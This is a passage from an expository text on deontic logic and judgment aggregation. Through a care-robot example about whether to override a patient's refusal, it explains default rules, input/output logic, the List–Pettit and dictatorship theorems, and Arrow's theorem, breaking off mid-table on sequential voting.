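Let r mean that the patient, being of sound mind, has refused help. On one reading of Adviser 2's view, the robot should normally call the doctor in an emergency, but r makes an exception. Unlike the robot in Chisholm's case, a robot that respects the refusal has not broken a duty, because the duty to call the doctor has given way to another consideration.

Default rules express this. A normal default, as the computer scientist Raymond Reiter defined it in 1980, lets one infer a from p as long as a is consistent with everything else one has concluded. Reasoning with defaults is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which cannot happen in propositional logic or standard deontic logic. Given only p, the robot concludes that it should call. If r is then added, and a stronger default leads from r to ¬a, the robot withdraws that conclusion.

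According to Steen, constrained input/output logic is closely related to normal defaults, and the care robot example shows how. The robot's norms are (p, a) and (r, ¬a), the facts are p and r, and the only constraint is that the output be consistent. There are two largest consistent sets of norms, each containing one norm. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever any of these sets yields, so the robot gets both a and ¬a, as two separate recommendations. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all the sets yield, which here is just logical truths, so the robot gets no advice.

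To get a decision, someone has to say which norm is stronger. Giving priority to (r, ¬a) would favour the patient's refusal, and giving priority to (p, a) would favour the alert. Neither ordering follows from the logic. The advisers disagree about which norm is stronger, so formalising the rule as a default makes their disagreement easier to locate but does not resolve it.

### What a machine can compute

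Once someone has written down the norms and the facts, Steen's program *rio* can compute a finite list of sentences from which the entire output follows. Earlier programs could check whether a particular sentence belonged to the output, so an agent relying on them would have to guess what its obligations might be and test each guess, and it might miss an important one. To the best of Steen's knowledge, *rio* is the first automated procedure to compute such a list. It covers eight unconstrained output operators and sixteen constrained set-ups.

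The procedure breaks the task into questions of propositional satisfiability, known as SAT: given some sentences, can they all be true together? The facts trigger a norm if they entail its condition, which is the case exactly when the facts and the negation of the condition cannot all be true. For the robot with the three norms above and the fact p, the steps under out₃ are these:

1. p and ¬p cannot both be true, so (p, a) applies. Add a to the list of obligations and, for the next steps, to the facts.
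2. p, a and ¬a cannot all be true, so (a, t) applies. Add t in the same way.
3. p, a, t and the negation of ¬a can all be true, so (¬a, ¬t) does not apply.

The result is the list a, t. A person can do this by hand with three norms, but legal codes contain many more. Researchers have encoded much of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in a richer version of input/output logic, and Steen mentions that knowledge base as a typical application.

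In the worst case, deciding whether an obligation belongs to an unconstrained output is as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of truth values, and constraints move the problem up another level of complexity. SAT programs often handle such problems well in practice, but *rio* is a prototype, and Steen demonstrates it on illustrative examples and a small case study. It also supports only propositional logic, so a user cannot state one rule for all patients and have it applied to each.

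The following table compares the languages, which differ in the questions the advisers could vote on and in what the robot could infer from the answers.

| Language | What it can express | Inferences it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | The difference between ¬Oa and O¬a. No consistent dilemmas, and no adequate account of duties after a violation | Agglomeration. From Oa to O(a∨b). From p and p→Oa to Oa |
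| Conditional obligation without factual detachment | Duties that depend on a violation | From Oa and O(t\|a) to Ot, but not from p and O(a\|p) to Oa |
| Conditional obligation with factual detachment | Duties that depend on a violation | From p and O(a\|p) to Oa, but not from Oa and O(t\|a) to Ot |
| Input/output logic | Norms without truth values. No negated or nested obligations | From the fact p and the norm (p, a) to the obligation a. With conflicting obligations, everything |
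| Constrained input/output logic | Norms without truth values, including violated and conflicting ones | The same step, for norms that the constraints leave in place |
| Default rules with priorities | Rules with exceptions | From p to a, unless a stronger rule or a known fact prevents it |

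## The List–Pettit impossibility theorem

The first impossibility theorem of judgment aggregation needs no special logic of obligation. It uses only "and" and "not", and a moral sentence can enter it as a single unit. To fit the theorem, the care robot's three advisers can answer these questions:

- p: The patient is in serious danger.
- q: Serious danger justifies overriding a patient's refusal.
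- p∧q: The patient is in serious danger, and serious danger justifies overriding a patient's refusal.

As before, adviser 1 accepts p and q, adviser 2 accepts only p, and adviser 3 accepts only q. By two votes to one, they accept p, accept q and reject p∧q.

### The statement

List and Pettit assume at least two advisers and an agenda that contains at least p, q, p∧q and ¬(p∧q), together with the negations of any other sentences on it. The sentences p and q are atomic, meaning that they have no logical parts, so an adviser can combine either answer on p with either answer on q. Every adviser's judgment set is complete, consistent and deductively closed. A set is deductively closed if it contains every sentence on the agenda that follows from its members. The theorem places three conditions on the aggregation rule:

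- Universal domain: the rule accepts every profile of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgment sets.
- Anonymity: if the advisers exchange judgment sets among themselves, the collective judgment set stays the same.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a sentence depends only on which advisers accept that sentence, and it depends on them in the same way for every sentence and every profile.

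The theorem states that no rule meeting these conditions always produces a collective judgment set that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

List and Pettit require deductive closure because they define consistency weakly. They call a set consistent if it never contains a sentence together with its negation. The set {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} passes this test, although its members cannot all be true. Closure rules it out, since p and q entail p∧q, and the set would then contain both p∧q and its negation. If "consistent" means that all the sentences can be true together, every complete and consistent set is already closed, and List drops the closure requirement in his later statement of the theorem. He also notes that p→q can replace p∧q, so the theorem covers the robot's original agenda of p, p→Oa and Oa.

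### The proof

Suppose a rule for n advisers meets all the conditions. The votes on any sentence form a pattern, such as yes-yes-no. By systematicity, this pattern alone determines whether the group accepts the sentence. By anonymity, the result stays the same when advisers exchange judgment sets, so yes-yes-no must have the same result as yes-no-yes. Only the number of supporters therefore matters. Let g(k) = 1 if the group accepts a sentence that exactly k advisers accept, and g(k) = 0 otherwise.

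Now compare a sentence with its negation. If k advisers accept the sentence, the other n−k accept its negation. The group must accept exactly one of the two, so

g(k) = 1 − g(n−k).

This fails when the number of advisers is even. Universal domain allows a profile in which exactly half of them accept p, and the equation then requires g(n/2) = 1 − g(n/2), which is impossible because g(n/2) is either 0 or 1. Two advisers who disagree about a single question are enough to produce this failure. Giving one adviser a casting vote would break the tie but violate anonymity. Counting every tie on p as a "no" would violate systematicity, because p and ¬p have equal support and only ¬p would pass.

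An odd number of advisers cannot tie, so the proof has to use the connection between the sentences. Let m = (n+1)/2, the smallest majority. List and Pettit construct the following profile for three or more advisers.

| | p | q | p∧q | ¬(p∧q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adviser 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Adviser 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Half of any remaining advisers | yes | yes | yes | no |
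| The other half | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of supporters | m | m | m−1 | m |

The sentences p, q and ¬(p∧q) each have m supporters, so the group accepts either all of them or none.

- If g(m) = 1, the group accepts p, q and ¬(p∧q). By closure it also accepts p∧q, and so contradicts itself.
- If g(m) = 0, the group rejects p, q and ¬(p∧q). By completeness it accepts ¬p, ¬q and p∧q. But p∧q entails p, so by closure the group accepts both p and ¬p.

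Both possibilities lead to a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

With three advisers, one can check every candidate rule by hand. The equation determines g(3) from g(0) and g(2) from g(1), so four rules remain. The table applies each rule to the three advisers.

| Rule | Accepts a sentence with | Collective judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2 or 3 supporters | p, q, ¬(p∧q) |
| Minority | 0 or 1 supporters | ¬p, ¬q, p∧q |
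| Even number | 0 or 2 supporters | p, q, ¬(p∧q) |
| Odd number | 1 or 3 supporters | ¬p, ¬q, p∧q |

With five advisers, eight rules would remain to check, and with 101 advisers, 2⁵¹. All of them fail on the profile above, because the contradiction depends only on whether a rule accepts a sentence that has m supporters.

In a companion paper, List and Pettit build on an observation by the mathematician Donald Saari and attribute the failure to the information such rules ignore. Imagine that advisers 1 and 2 both accept p and q but reject p∧q, while adviser 3 rejects p and q but accepts p∧q. All three contradict themselves, yet the totals are the same as before, with two votes for p, two for q and one for p∧q. A rule that uses only the totals must therefore give the same result for these advisers as for the consistent ones. List and Pettit allow two readings. One can keep the conditions and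 take the lost information to explain the paradox, or one can conclude that it was a mistake to expect consistent results from such rules. Which reading to choose depends on how good the conditions are, and for moral questions each condition is open to challenge.

### Cruel and bigoted judgments

List and Pettit call universal domain "scarcely contestable", because a satisfactory procedure should not depend on which views people happen to hold. But an adviser could consistently think that the robot ought to alert the doctor only for patients of his own religion, and universal domain would require the rule to accept his judgments. The operator could reasonably object that they should have no influence on anyone's care.

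Excluding this adviser would not avoid the theorem, however. With three advisers, the proof needs only the three judgment sets in the table, none of which is cruel, and the six ways of distributing them. To avoid the contradiction, the operator would have to exclude one of these sets, perhaps the one that lets patients refuse help even when they are in danger, a view many thoughtful people hold. So the theorem remains a problem even for someone who rejects universal domain as a moral demand.

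It is also hard to say who should decide which moral views to exclude, since the advisers may disagree about that as well. A safer protection against bigotry is to keep some questions off the agenda. If the robot may not consider a patient's religion, the advisers never vote on whether it matters, and the rule can accept every profile on the remaining questions.

A milder restriction concerns how views are distributed across the group, not their content. Suppose the advisers can stand in a line so that, for every sentence, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. List proved that majority voting is then consistent for an odd number of advisers, because the majority always agrees with the adviser in the middle. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but List stresses that some groups are more divided than others. The operator of a robot that serves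 many different families could not count on this pattern.

### Those with more at stake or more experience

List and Pettit defend anonymity by arguing that the size of a majority may matter, but not who belongs to it. This is less obvious when one of the advisers is the patient, who will live with the result, or a nurse who has seen hundreds of similar nights. Giving the nurse's view of the symptoms no more weight than a layman's discards useful evidence. The objection is stronger when the voters are rule systems, since few people would let a manufacturer's guidelines cancel out a law.

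Giving some voters more weight does not solve the problem. With three advisers and no ties, if the nurse's weight is less than that of the other two combined, any two advisers still outvote the third, as under simple majority voting. If it is greater, the nurse decides everything.

Larger groups allow intermediate weights, but the contradiction can return. Suppose the nurse has three votes and four other advisers have one each, so four of the seven votes decide. The nurse accepts p and q, one adviser accepts only p, another accepts only q, and the other two accept neither. Then p and q receive four votes each, while p∧q receives only the nurse's three. List reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees that generalizes the point. If the anonymity condition is dropped, the only rules that meet the other conditions copy the judgment set of one fixed person.

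There is also a moral case for equal votes. People disagree about who counts as affected (the patient certainly, but perhaps also the daughter who would have to live with the loss), and a nurse's experience with symptoms does not make her an authority on when a refusal is binding. Anonymity applies only to the counting, so the nurse can still explain the symptoms to the others before they vote. Fixed rule systems cannot learn from one another in this way, so giving them equal weight needs some other justification.

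### Questions of fact and questions of principle

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on each sentence to depend only on the votes on that sentence, and neutrality requires the group to use the same criterion for all sentences. In the robot's case, p is mostly a question of fact and q is a question of principle, so a hospital might well let a simple majority settle whether a patient is in danger but require unanimity before overriding a refusal.

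A defender of neutrality can reply that the boundary between the two kinds of question is unclear. Whether a danger is "serious" depends partly on what matters in a life. Raising the threshold for q also lowers the threshold for ¬q, so whoever does so has already taken a side on the moral question.

But taking a side may sometimes be right, and on List and Pettit's smallest agenda it is enough to avoid the theorem. They call systematicity demanding, and ask in a note whether their result would still hold if the common criterion applied only to sentences of the same grammatical form. On this agenda, it would not. Suppose the group accepts each of p, q and p∧q if every adviser accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. All the advisers accept p∧q exactly when they all accept p and all accept q, so the collective judgments are always complete and consistent. The rule is anonymous and independent.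 It violates only neutrality, because it makes these three sentences harder to accept than their negations.

For the robot, this rule works as a presumption in favour of the patient's refusal, which many people would defend on moral grounds. But if two of the three advisers think that the patient is in serious danger, the group still declares that the patient is not. Such a presumption also doesn't work for every agenda. If the group required unanimity for p, p→Oa and Oa, it would reject all three in the original example, which is inconsistent because rejecting p→Oa entails accepting p. List adds that giving up neutrality alone does not generally avoid impossibility results when the sentences have richer connections.

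Independence is harder to defend. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, calls it "strong and not very plausible". Suppose adviser 1 still accepts both p and q, but advisers 2 and 3 now both accept q and reject p. The votes on p∧q are unchanged, with one in favour and two against. But a majority now shares a reason for rejecting p∧q, that the patient is not in serious danger, whereas in the original case no reason for rejecting it had majority support. Under independence, the collective verdict on p∧q cannot depend on this difference, although in moral matters people usually want to know the reasons for a verdict too.

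The best argument for independence is that it helps prevent dishonest voting. If the verdict on p∧q depended on the votes on p, adviser 2, who wants the robot to respect the refusal, could pretend to think that the patient was safe. List reports that a rule prevents this kind of manipulation if and only if it is independent and extra support for a sentence never causes the group to reject it. This is a good reason to be cautious about giving up independence in a committee of people, but a much weaker one when the voters are moral theories, which cannot misreport their judgments to influence the outcome.

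### Questions a group might leave open

Completeness requires the group to answer every question on its agenda. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List describes legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat but disagree about why. Some value its beauty, some see it as part of God's creation, and some want the income from tourism. An official statement that the habitat deserves protection as God's creation would offend atheists who support the policy. On what List calls the minimal liberal account, the legislature should therefore decide on the policy and leave the reasons to its members.

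If the robot's advisers did this, they would vote only on Oa. With an odd number of advisers, majority voting on one question is complete and consistent, so the theorem no longer applies. But the group would have no answer for a family that asked why the robot kept silent. On the opposing view, which List calls the comprehensive deliberative account, a decision is legitimate only if the group has also decided on reasons that support it. The group may also need its judgment on q for later patients who refuse help.

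The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors calls completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption". List agrees that the case for it is weaker than the case for consistency, but replies that an agenda often consists of exactly the questions that need an answer. For the robot, this need is clearest with Oa, because staying silent while the advisers disagree has the same consequences for the patient as deciding not to call. It is much less clear that the robot needs an official answer to a deep question about the value of life. It therefore seems better to require completeness for questions about what to do, and to require it for reasons only when later decisions depend on them.

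Consistency is harder to give up. According to *Collective Wisdom*, people would hardly regard an expert panel or a court as wise if its judgments were not even minimally coherent, however accurate some of them were. Even believers in genuine moral dilemmas can keep consistency if the group's logic omits axiom D. Consistency rules out accepting both Oa and its negation.

A different objection to deductive closure is that advisers, like the expert on car emissions, can be fairly sure of p and of q without being confident of both together. A group might then sensibly accept p and q while withholding judgment on p∧q. List and Pettit reject this option because a group that also accepted ¬(p∧q) would contradict itself as soon as it inferred p∧q from p and q. Their reply is convincing for a robot that has to reason from the collective judgments, but less so for a record of what people find probable.

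### How much follows

The theorem states that every rule meeting the conditions fails on at least one profile, but not how common such profiles are. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculated how often majority voting produces an inconsistency, assuming that the advisers judge independently of one another and that each has the same probability of holding a given judgment set. The table gives some of his results, with rounded probabilities.

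| Chance that an adviser accepts both p and q / only p / only q / neither | 3 advisers | 101 advisers | 1,001 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 58% | 74% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 42% | 26% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

As the group grows, the probability of an inconsistency approaches one if each adviser is more likely than not to accept p, and more likely than not to accept q, but less likely than not to accept both. A small change in opinion can therefore have a large effect. If these conditions hold and each adviser has a 49 per cent chance of accepting both sentences, a large group is almost certain to be inconsistent, but raising that chance to 51 per cent makes the probability approach zero.

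List concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. His figures support this for large groups whose opinions fall in the dangerous range, but for a panel of three, the risk in these examples stays between 9 and 22 per cent. The figures are not forecasts for a real committee, because advisers who talk to one another or read the same guidelines do not judge independently.

List and Pettit treat the theorem as a guide to when groups can reach collective decisions and to the limits of doing so mechanically, and they warn against reading it as a proof that democratic aggregation is impossible. The theorem also does not show that morality is contradictory. Each adviser in the refuting profile is consistent, and one of them may be right about everything. If the patient is in serious danger and serious danger justifies overriding a refusal, adviser 1 has made no mistake. The proof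 does not depend on which sentences are true, and it works the same way for a valid contract and a breach, so someone who took it as evidence against moral truth would have to draw the same conclusion about contracts.

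## Which sets of moral questions the impossibility results cover

The List–Pettit theorem concerns agendas that contain two atomic sentences and a compound of them. Many moral agendas have a different form. Advisers may have to rank three acts, for example, or judge two obligations and their combination. Whether they can safely vote on such questions depends on how the questions are logically connected, not on their subject. If the advisers judge only whether the patient is in danger and whether the robot ought to water the plants, majority voting cannot produce a contradiction, because every pair of answers is consistent.

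### When majority voting is safe

A set of sentences is minimal inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one leaves a consistent set. The care robot's agenda contains such a set, {p, p→Oa, ¬Oa}. An adviser can consistently accept any two of these sentences but not all three.

With an odd number of advisers, three or more, majority voting always gives consistent judgments if and only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. If the largest has two, inconsistent majority judgments would have to include two sentences that contradict each other. This is impossible because any two majorities share at least one adviser, and a consistent adviser cannot accept both sentences.

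*A generalised model of judgment aggregation* (Dietrich 2004) shows how to produce a contradiction for agendas with a larger minimal inconsistent set. The voters are divided into three equal camps, and each camp rejects a different member of the set and accepts all the others. Every camp is consistent, but each sentence in the set has the support of at least two thirds of the voters. The robot's three advisers are divided in exactly this way, since adviser 1 rejects ¬Oa, adviser 2 rejects the rule, and adviser 3 rejects p.

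### The dictatorship theorem

Some rules other than majority voting may still work on such agendas. Identifying the agendas on which every reasonable independent rule fails requires two more conditions.

The main condition is path-connectedness. A sentence x conditionally entails a sentence y if x and some further sentences on the agenda together entail y. The further sentences must be consistent with x and with ¬y, so that they neither rule out x nor entail y by themselves. For example, p conditionally entails Oa because p and the rule p→Oa together entail Oa. An agenda is path-connected if a chain of conditional entailments leads from each sentence on it to every other. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe introduced this condition in 2002 under the name "total blockedness".

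The even-negation condition is easier to meet. It requires a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members. Negating p and ¬Oa in the robot's set gives the consistent set {¬p, p→Oa, Oa}, which is the view of someone who thinks the patient is safe but sees another reason to call. The robot's agenda therefore meets the condition.

*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) and *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) independently prove that if an agenda is path-connected and meets the even-negation condition, the only rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, independence and the unanimity principle are dictatorships. A dictatorship always copies the judgment set of one fixed adviser. When the voters are moral theories, a robot that uses a dictatorship follows a single theory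 whatever the others imply.

Dokow and Holzman also proved the converse for finite agendas and at least three advisers. If an agenda lacks either property, some non-dictatorial rule satisfies all four requirements. The theorem therefore identifies exactly which of these agendas lead to the impossibility. Unlike the List–Pettit theorem, it does not assume neutrality, and it replaces anonymity with the much weaker requirement that nobody dictates. But it adds the unanimity principle and requires more connections between the questions.

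The even-negation condition fails only for agendas that can be written with no connectives except "not" and "if and only if". Suppose the advisers judge p, Oa and "the robot ought to alert the doctor if and only if the patient is in serious danger". This agenda is path-connected, but three advisers can reach consistent group judgments by accepting whatever an odd number of them accept. The rule is independent and respects unanimity. It is perverse, however, because a sentence with one supporter passes and then fails when a second adviser accepts it. Dokow and Holzman call this way of avoiding the impossibility narrow and unattractive.

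Nehring and Puppe had already excluded such rules by requiring monotonicity, meaning that extra support for a sentence never causes the group to reject it. With this requirement, path-connectedness alone leads to dictatorship. List presents their results alongside the others, and all of them concern rules with universal domain and collective rationality.

| Agenda | Further requirements on the rule | Rules that remain |
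|---|---|---|
| Minimal inconsistent set of three or more, even-negation condition | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Minimal inconsistent set of three or more | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships |
| Path-connected, even-negation condition | Independence, unanimity | Dictatorships |
| Path-connected | Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Dictatorships |

An inverse dictatorship accepts exactly what one fixed adviser rejects. The unanimity principle rules it out, and few people would object. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends the results of Dokow and Holzman to rules that need not respect unanimity. It also provides a version of the main proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them.

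### Arrow's theorem as a special case

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule combines individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Dietrich and List derive his theorem, for rankings without ties, by treating a ranking as a set of judgments. For example, the options might be alerting the doctor (a), calling the family (f) and waiting (w), with a≻f meaning "alerting the doctor is better than calling the family". The logic assumes that "better than" is transitive, that it never holds in both directions, and that it holds in one direction between any two different acts, so rejecting a≻f amounts to accepting f≻a.

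The three advisers who produced Condorcet's voting paradox ranked the acts a, f, w; f, w, a; and w, a, f. Majorities accept a≻f, f≻w and w≻a. These form a minimal inconsistent set of three, and as Mongin points out, Condorcet himself described the majority's propositions as an "inconsistent system". Negating a≻f and f≻w gives the ranking w, f, a, so the even-negation condition holds. The agenda is also path-connected, because conditional entailments run in a circle through all six judgments:

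| From | With the help of | To |
|---|---|---|
| a≻f | f≻w | a≻w |
| a≻w | f≻a | f≻w |
| f≻w | w≻a | f≻a |
| f≻a | w≻f | w≻a |
| w≻a | a≻f | w≻f |
| w≻f | a≻w | a≻f |

The dictatorship theorem applies, and Arrow's theorem follows from it. With more than three acts, overlapping groups of three connect all the judgments in the same way.

This agenda is small enough to show how the proof works. A set of advisers wins on a judgment if the group accepts the judgment whenever exactly those advisers do. Independence means that whether the group accepts a judgment depends only on which advisers accept it.

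1. A set that wins on one judgment wins on all. Suppose G wins on a≻f. Let the members of G rank the acts a, f, w, and let everyone else rank them f, w, a. All the advisers accept f≻w, so the group does too. It also accepts a≻f, and by transitivity a≻w. Only the members of G accept a≻w, so G wins on that as well. The same argument works for each step around the circle.
2. A winning set still wins when it gains members. Suppose G wins and H contains G. Let the members of G rank w, a, f, the other members of H rank w, f, a, and everyone else rank f, w, a. The group accepts w≻a unanimously and a≻f because of G, so it must accept w≻f. Exactly the members of H accept this, so H wins.
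3. The overlap of two winning sets wins. Suppose G and H win. Let the advisers in both sets rank a, f, w, those only in G rank w, a, f, and everyone else rank f, w, a. The group accepts a≻f because of G. It accepts f≻w because all of H does, perhaps with others. It must then accept a≻w, which only the advisers in both sets accept.
4. By repeating step 3, one finds that the advisers who belong to every winning set form a winning set themselves. By the unanimity principle, this set is not empty. Take any adviser in it. When this adviser accepts a judgment, the opponents lack a member that every winning set has, so they lose and the group accepts the judgment. The adviser is a dictator.

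Step 3 uses the rankings from Condorcet's paradox, with sets of advisers in place of single advisers. The example that shows majority voting fails is therefore also a large part of the proof that every other independent rule fails.

Dietrich and List acknowledge the objection that preferences are more like desires than beliefs. The objection is weaker for moral rankings, because someone who says that alerting the doctor is better than waiting is making a judgment. The restriction to strict rankings matters more, because an adviser may think two acts are equally good. For rankings with ties, the theorem implies only a slightly weaker form of Arrow's result.

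An adviser may also think that two acts cannot be compared. Dietrich finds that when advisers also vote on the principles of ranking, the group's judgments can be inconsistent with only two options instead of three. Suppose one adviser thinks alerting the doctor is at least as good as waiting, but not the reverse. A second thinks waiting is at least as good as alerting, but not the reverse. Both hold that any two acts are comparable. The third denies this and rejects both comparisons. By two votes to one, the group decides that neither act is at least as good as the other and that all acts are comparable. Dietrich shows that on such agendas, every systematic rule with universal domain and collective rationality is a dictatorship.

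### The care robot's agenda

Dietrich and List observe that an agenda of the form p, p→Oa, Oa is not path-connected. Chains of conditional entailment lead from p, ¬(p→Oa) and ¬Oa to the negations of these sentences, but no chain leads back. For instance, p and the rule p→Oa entail Oa, but no consistent combination of sentences on this agenda lets one infer p from Oa.

The converse of the theorem implies that a non-dictatorial independent rule exists. One such rule is the unanimity rule used earlier to avoid the List–Pettit theorem on its smallest agenda. Here it accepts each of p, ¬(p→Oa) and ¬Oa only if every adviser accepts it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The rule is again consistent because ¬(p→Oa) is equivalent to p∧¬Oa, and all the advisers accept this conjunction exactly when they all accept p and all accept ¬Oa.

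The rule satisfies every requirement of the dictatorship theorem. Its drawback is that a single adviser can trigger the alert. If 100 advisers think the robot ought to respect the patient's refusal and one disagrees, the robot calls the doctor.

As a group, the three original advisers judge that the patient is not in serious danger and that the robot ought to alert the doctor. These judgments are consistent, but no adviser holds both. The patient's daughter would learn that the robot had called the doctor for a patient judged not to be in serious danger, and she would find no explanation in the record.

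The operator cannot avoid this drawback by choosing a different independent rule. Dokow and Holzman show that on the agenda p, q, p∧q, the only independent rules that respect unanimity require agreement among all members of some fixed panel and ignore everyone else. The robot's agenda has the same structure, so the operator can choose only who sits on the panel. Each panel member can trigger the alert alone, and if the panel has only one member, the rule is a dictatorship.

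Even this way out fails if the advisers also judge one more natural proposition, Oa→p (the robot ought to alert the doctor only if the patient is in serious danger). All three accept it, since none of them both accepts Oa and rejects p.

| | p | p→Oa | Oa | Oa→p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unanimity for p, ¬(p→Oa) and ¬Oa | no | yes | yes | yes |

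The last row is inconsistent, because Oa and Oa→p entail p. No other independent rule would help either, because the larger agenda has the same structure as an example for which Dokow and Holzman prove impossibility, whose questions are p, q, "p and q" and "p or q". An operator who relies on a gap in the connections between questions must therefore check every question added later.

### How the choice of logic changes the result

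Whether a set of moral judgments is inconsistent can depend on the logic of "ought". Let b now stand for calling the daughter. Adviser 1 thinks the robot ought to alert the doctor, ought to call the daughter, and ought to do both. Adviser 2 accepts only the duty to alert the doctor, and adviser 3 only the duty to call the daughter. A majority accepts each of Oa, Ob and ¬O(a∧b).

In standard deontic logic, accepting Oa and Ob while rejecting O(a∧b) is a contradiction, because O(a∧b) follows from Oa and Ob by agglomeration. Without agglomeration, these judgments are consistent. If the logic keeps inheritance, so that O(a∧b) still entails Oa and Ob, the largest minimal inconsistent sets on this agenda have two members, so majority voting always produces consistent judgments.

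Dropping agglomeration does little harm here, since a robot that makes both calls fulfils each duty. If the robot cannot combine the acts, however, the majority may give it two duties that it cannot both fulfil. Whether agglomeration holds also depends on the operator. Dietrich notes that agglomeration may be reasonable for "it is desirable that" but not for "it is probable that", because two probable things need not be probable together. If the advisers mean "a is probably obligatory", their majority judgments may not conflict.

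The original example depends in the same way on factual detachment. Without it, the majority's judgments p, O(a|p) and ¬Oa do not conflict. If nothing else connects the three sentences, the advisers can vote on them without risk of contradiction, but the robot can no longer work out what to do from the rule and the fact.

If the logic does include factual detachment, majority voting fails as before, but the conditional form still helps. Since rejecting O(a|p) does not commit an adviser to p, the only remaining obstacle is the set {p, O(a|p), ¬Oa}. The group can accept each of these three propositions only when more than two thirds of the advisers vote for it, and otherwise accept its negation. Any three majorities of that size share at least one adviser, so the result is consistent. With 100 advisers, it then takes 34 to trigger the alert instead of one.

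### Which logics the theorem covers

Dietrich shows that one can state these results without choosing a particular logic. In his model, a logic consists of a set of sentences, a "not", and a relation of entailment that meets three requirements:

- Self-entailment: every sentence entails itself.
- Monotonicity: adding premises never removes a conclusion.
- Completability: the empty set is consistent, and one can extend every consistent set to a consistent set that answers every question.

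Two further requirements matter only for some results: that a set of sentences inconsistent with ¬p entails p, and that whatever follows from a set follows from finitely many of its members. Dietrich and List's proof of the dictatorship theorem needs only the three requirements in the list. Propositional logic, standard deontic logic and the usual logics of conditionals meet those three requirements. The output operators of input/output logic, if read as entailment, do not meet all three, because p need not be among the obligations that p triggers.

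Moral reasoning with exceptions violates monotonicity, since a patient's refusal can cancel the duty to call the doctor. Accepting such an exception can reconcile majority judgments that would otherwise conflict. If the majority accepts that the patient validly refused, it can consistently judge that the patient is in danger, that danger normally requires calling the doctor, and that the robot has no duty to call.

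But the advisers may disagree about whether the patient was of sound mind and whether a refusal outweighs the danger. Once these questions join Oa on the agenda, the advisers can split over them as they did over p and the rule. *Judgment aggregation in nonmonotonic logic* (Wen, 2018) argues that the field should use nonmonotonic logics, which Dietrich's model excludes. It extends the model to a large class of them and proves that certain typical impossibility results still hold, so allowing for exceptions does not avoid these results in general.

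In *Democracy + Logic*, Wen proposes using such logics for another purpose, to resolve an inconsistency that a majority vote has already produced. The group's final judgment on a sentence may then depend on which other sentences have passed, so this approach gives up independence.

Using a fuzzy logic, in which sentences can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, doesn't reduce the conflict if the advisers still have to answer yes or no. Dietrich describes a fuzzy logic in which a sentence counts as sufficiently true if its degree of truth is above a fixed threshold. This logic meets his three requirements, so the impossibility results apply to it.

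The results change more when the advisers can submit degrees instead of yes-or-no moral judgments. Duddy and Piggins (2013), in *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, identify the exact condition under which graded collective judgments can be deductively closed without giving anyone a veto. Fermüller (2024), in *Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics*, reports that most results on graded judgments are negative, but finds more ways to reach a consistent outcome when the graded sentences say what should or should not be the case. He adapts a fuzzy deontic logic that Pilar Dellunde and Lluís Godo published in 2008.

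Averaging is the obvious way to combine degrees of truth, and Fermüller and Uhl (2025), in *Some Consistency Results for Many-Valued Judgment Aggregation*, prove that it gives consistent results on certain types of agenda. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the averages for the care robot are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for the rule and 1/3 for Oa. In the logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, the value of an if-then sentence is 1 minus any amount by which its if-clause is truer than its then-clause. The rule should therefore have the value 1 − (2/3 − 1/3) = 2/3, which matches its average.

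This agreement does not always hold. Suppose there are only two advisers, adviser 2 and someone who thinks the patient is safe but sees another reason to call. All three averages are then 1/2, although the rule should have the value 1. Even where the averages are consistent and Oa has the value 1/3, the robot must either call or not call. If it acts on every sentence with a value above 1/2, it accepts p and the rule but rejects Oa, which is the contradiction that majority voting produced.

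## Deciding the reasons first, and dividing questions among people

A group that wants a definite answer to every question must give up one of the conditions behind the impossibility theorems, and List considers independence the most promising one to drop. Without independence, the group's judgment on one sentence may depend on the votes on other sentences, so the advisers can vote on some questions and derive the answers to the rest.

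### Three ways of voting

Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each sentence it has chosen as a premise and accepts whatever follows from the results. If the care robot's advisers choose p and p→Oa as premises, both pass by two votes to one. Oa follows, so the robot alerts the doctor. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on Oa, which loses by two to one. The robot stays silent, and the group makes no judgment on the patient's condition or on the rule.

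Votes on premises do not always settle the conclusion. If two of the three advisers think the patient is safe, the group accepts ¬p, and with the ordinary arrow it must then also accept p→Oa. Together these judgments do not settle Oa, because the robot might have some other reason to call. But on the agenda p, q, p∧q, the answers to p and q always determine the answer to p∧q.

Sequential voting also covers the cases that the premises leave open. The group takes the questions in a fixed order. If its earlier judgments imply an answer to the next question, it accepts that answer. Otherwise it takes a majority vote. The table shows the results for the three advisers under three of the six possible orders, because swapping the first two questions does not change the result.

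| Order of questions | Accepted by vote | Derived | The robot | Same judgments as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
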